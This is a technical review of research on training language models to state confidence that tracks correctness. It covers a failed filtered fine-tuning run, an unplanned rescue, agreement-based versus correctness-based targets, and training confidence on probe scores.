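The attempt failed. On 1,000 new questions, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points. By the rules he had set in advance, the project should stop.

The filter had removed nearly all the examples of low confidence. Of the 1,107 remaining questions, the model had answered 963 correctly all ten times, so it could do well in training by almost always writing 95%.

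Cacioli then ran an unplanned second version without the filter. AUROC rose to 0.774. The model now wrote 5% for about half its answers, of which 22% were right, and 95% for the other half, of which 77% were right. When he trained another copy with the targets shuffled between questions, its AUROC was 0.501, so the format of the training examples can't explain the improvement.

This rescue deserves more weight than a success found by trying many variations, because Cacioli changed one thing and the training targets alone explain the original failure. But he made the change after seeing the first result and tested it on the same 1,000 questions, with one model and one random seed. He also reports the gain as 0.168, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.132 to 0.203, although the two AUROCs differ by 0.220. Accuracy again fell by 7.5 points, so part of the improvement could come from the model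 giving different answers whose errors were easier to recognize.

The rescue justifies a new preregistered test, with several seeds and the original model's answers held fixed, but it doesn't show that the method works in general. The rise in MMLU accuracy from 54.2% to 77.4% after training on trivia needs particular caution. Cacioli used different programs to extract the original and trained models' answers, and the trained model's shorter replies may account for some of the rise.

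### Agreement targets and correctness targets

Cacioli describes his targets as self-consistency, but he counted right answers, which requires an answer key. For the sotorasib question, agreement alone can give different targets:

| Ten sampled answers | Share that agree with the most common answer | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Ten G12C | 100% | 100% |
| Six G12D, four G12C | 60% | 40% |
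| Ten G12D | 100% | 0% |

The last row shows a repeated error. A model trained on agreement learns to state 100% for it, just as it does for the first row, so it misses repeated errors as a semantic entropy probe does. A proper scoring rule doesn't help, because a model trained on agreement scores best by stating the expected agreement rather than the chance that the answer is right.

Other output-based scores would also be poor training targets for questions about popular misconceptions. None of the three that Cho and colleagues tested on TruthfulQA had an AUROC above 0.64.

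Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for training models to be consistent across related questions, often without using outside facts. They recommend combining this with an ordinary training objective to prevent trivial solutions. Repeated errors are a good reason to combine them, because a model that always wrongly answers G12D and always states 100% confidence is perfectly consistent. Training for consistency alone could even turn confabulations into repeated errors, which sampling would not detect.

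Correctness labels at least penalize high confidence in a repeated error. But the model can single out that error only if it has an internal sign of doubt or has learned from the labels which topics it gets wrong. When Cheang and colleagues used labels to train Llama to refuse on associated errors, it refused on only a third of new ones. The main results from Damani and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues average over all errors, so they don't show how much the methods help with repeated ones.

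### Training on probe scores

If a probe already detects a sign of error, its scores can serve as training targets for the model's stated confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) does this with reasoning models. The researchers train a probe to predict whether answers are right, then calibrate its scores. They replace the confidence stated in the model's own responses with those scores and train the model on the edited responses. Users can then read the confidence in the model's text without needing the probe. According to the paper, Cacioli has tried a similar method in parallel, with more emphasis on ranking answers than on calibration.

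A suitable probe should rank answers better than the confidence it replaces, and better calibration alone doesn't show that it does. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe of a forecasting model had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. Forecasts stated at 93% were right 70% of the time, and those stated at 75% were right 44% of the time. A table that replaced 93% with 70% and 75% with 44% would correct much of this overconfidence without using the hidden states.

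Training can bring an internal signal into the output, where any output-based method can use it. It can't create a signal the model lacks, unless the model learns something new from the labels. A model trained to copy a probe also copies its weaknesses. If the probe gives G12D the same score as a right answer, a model that copies it perfectly will state the same confidence for both.
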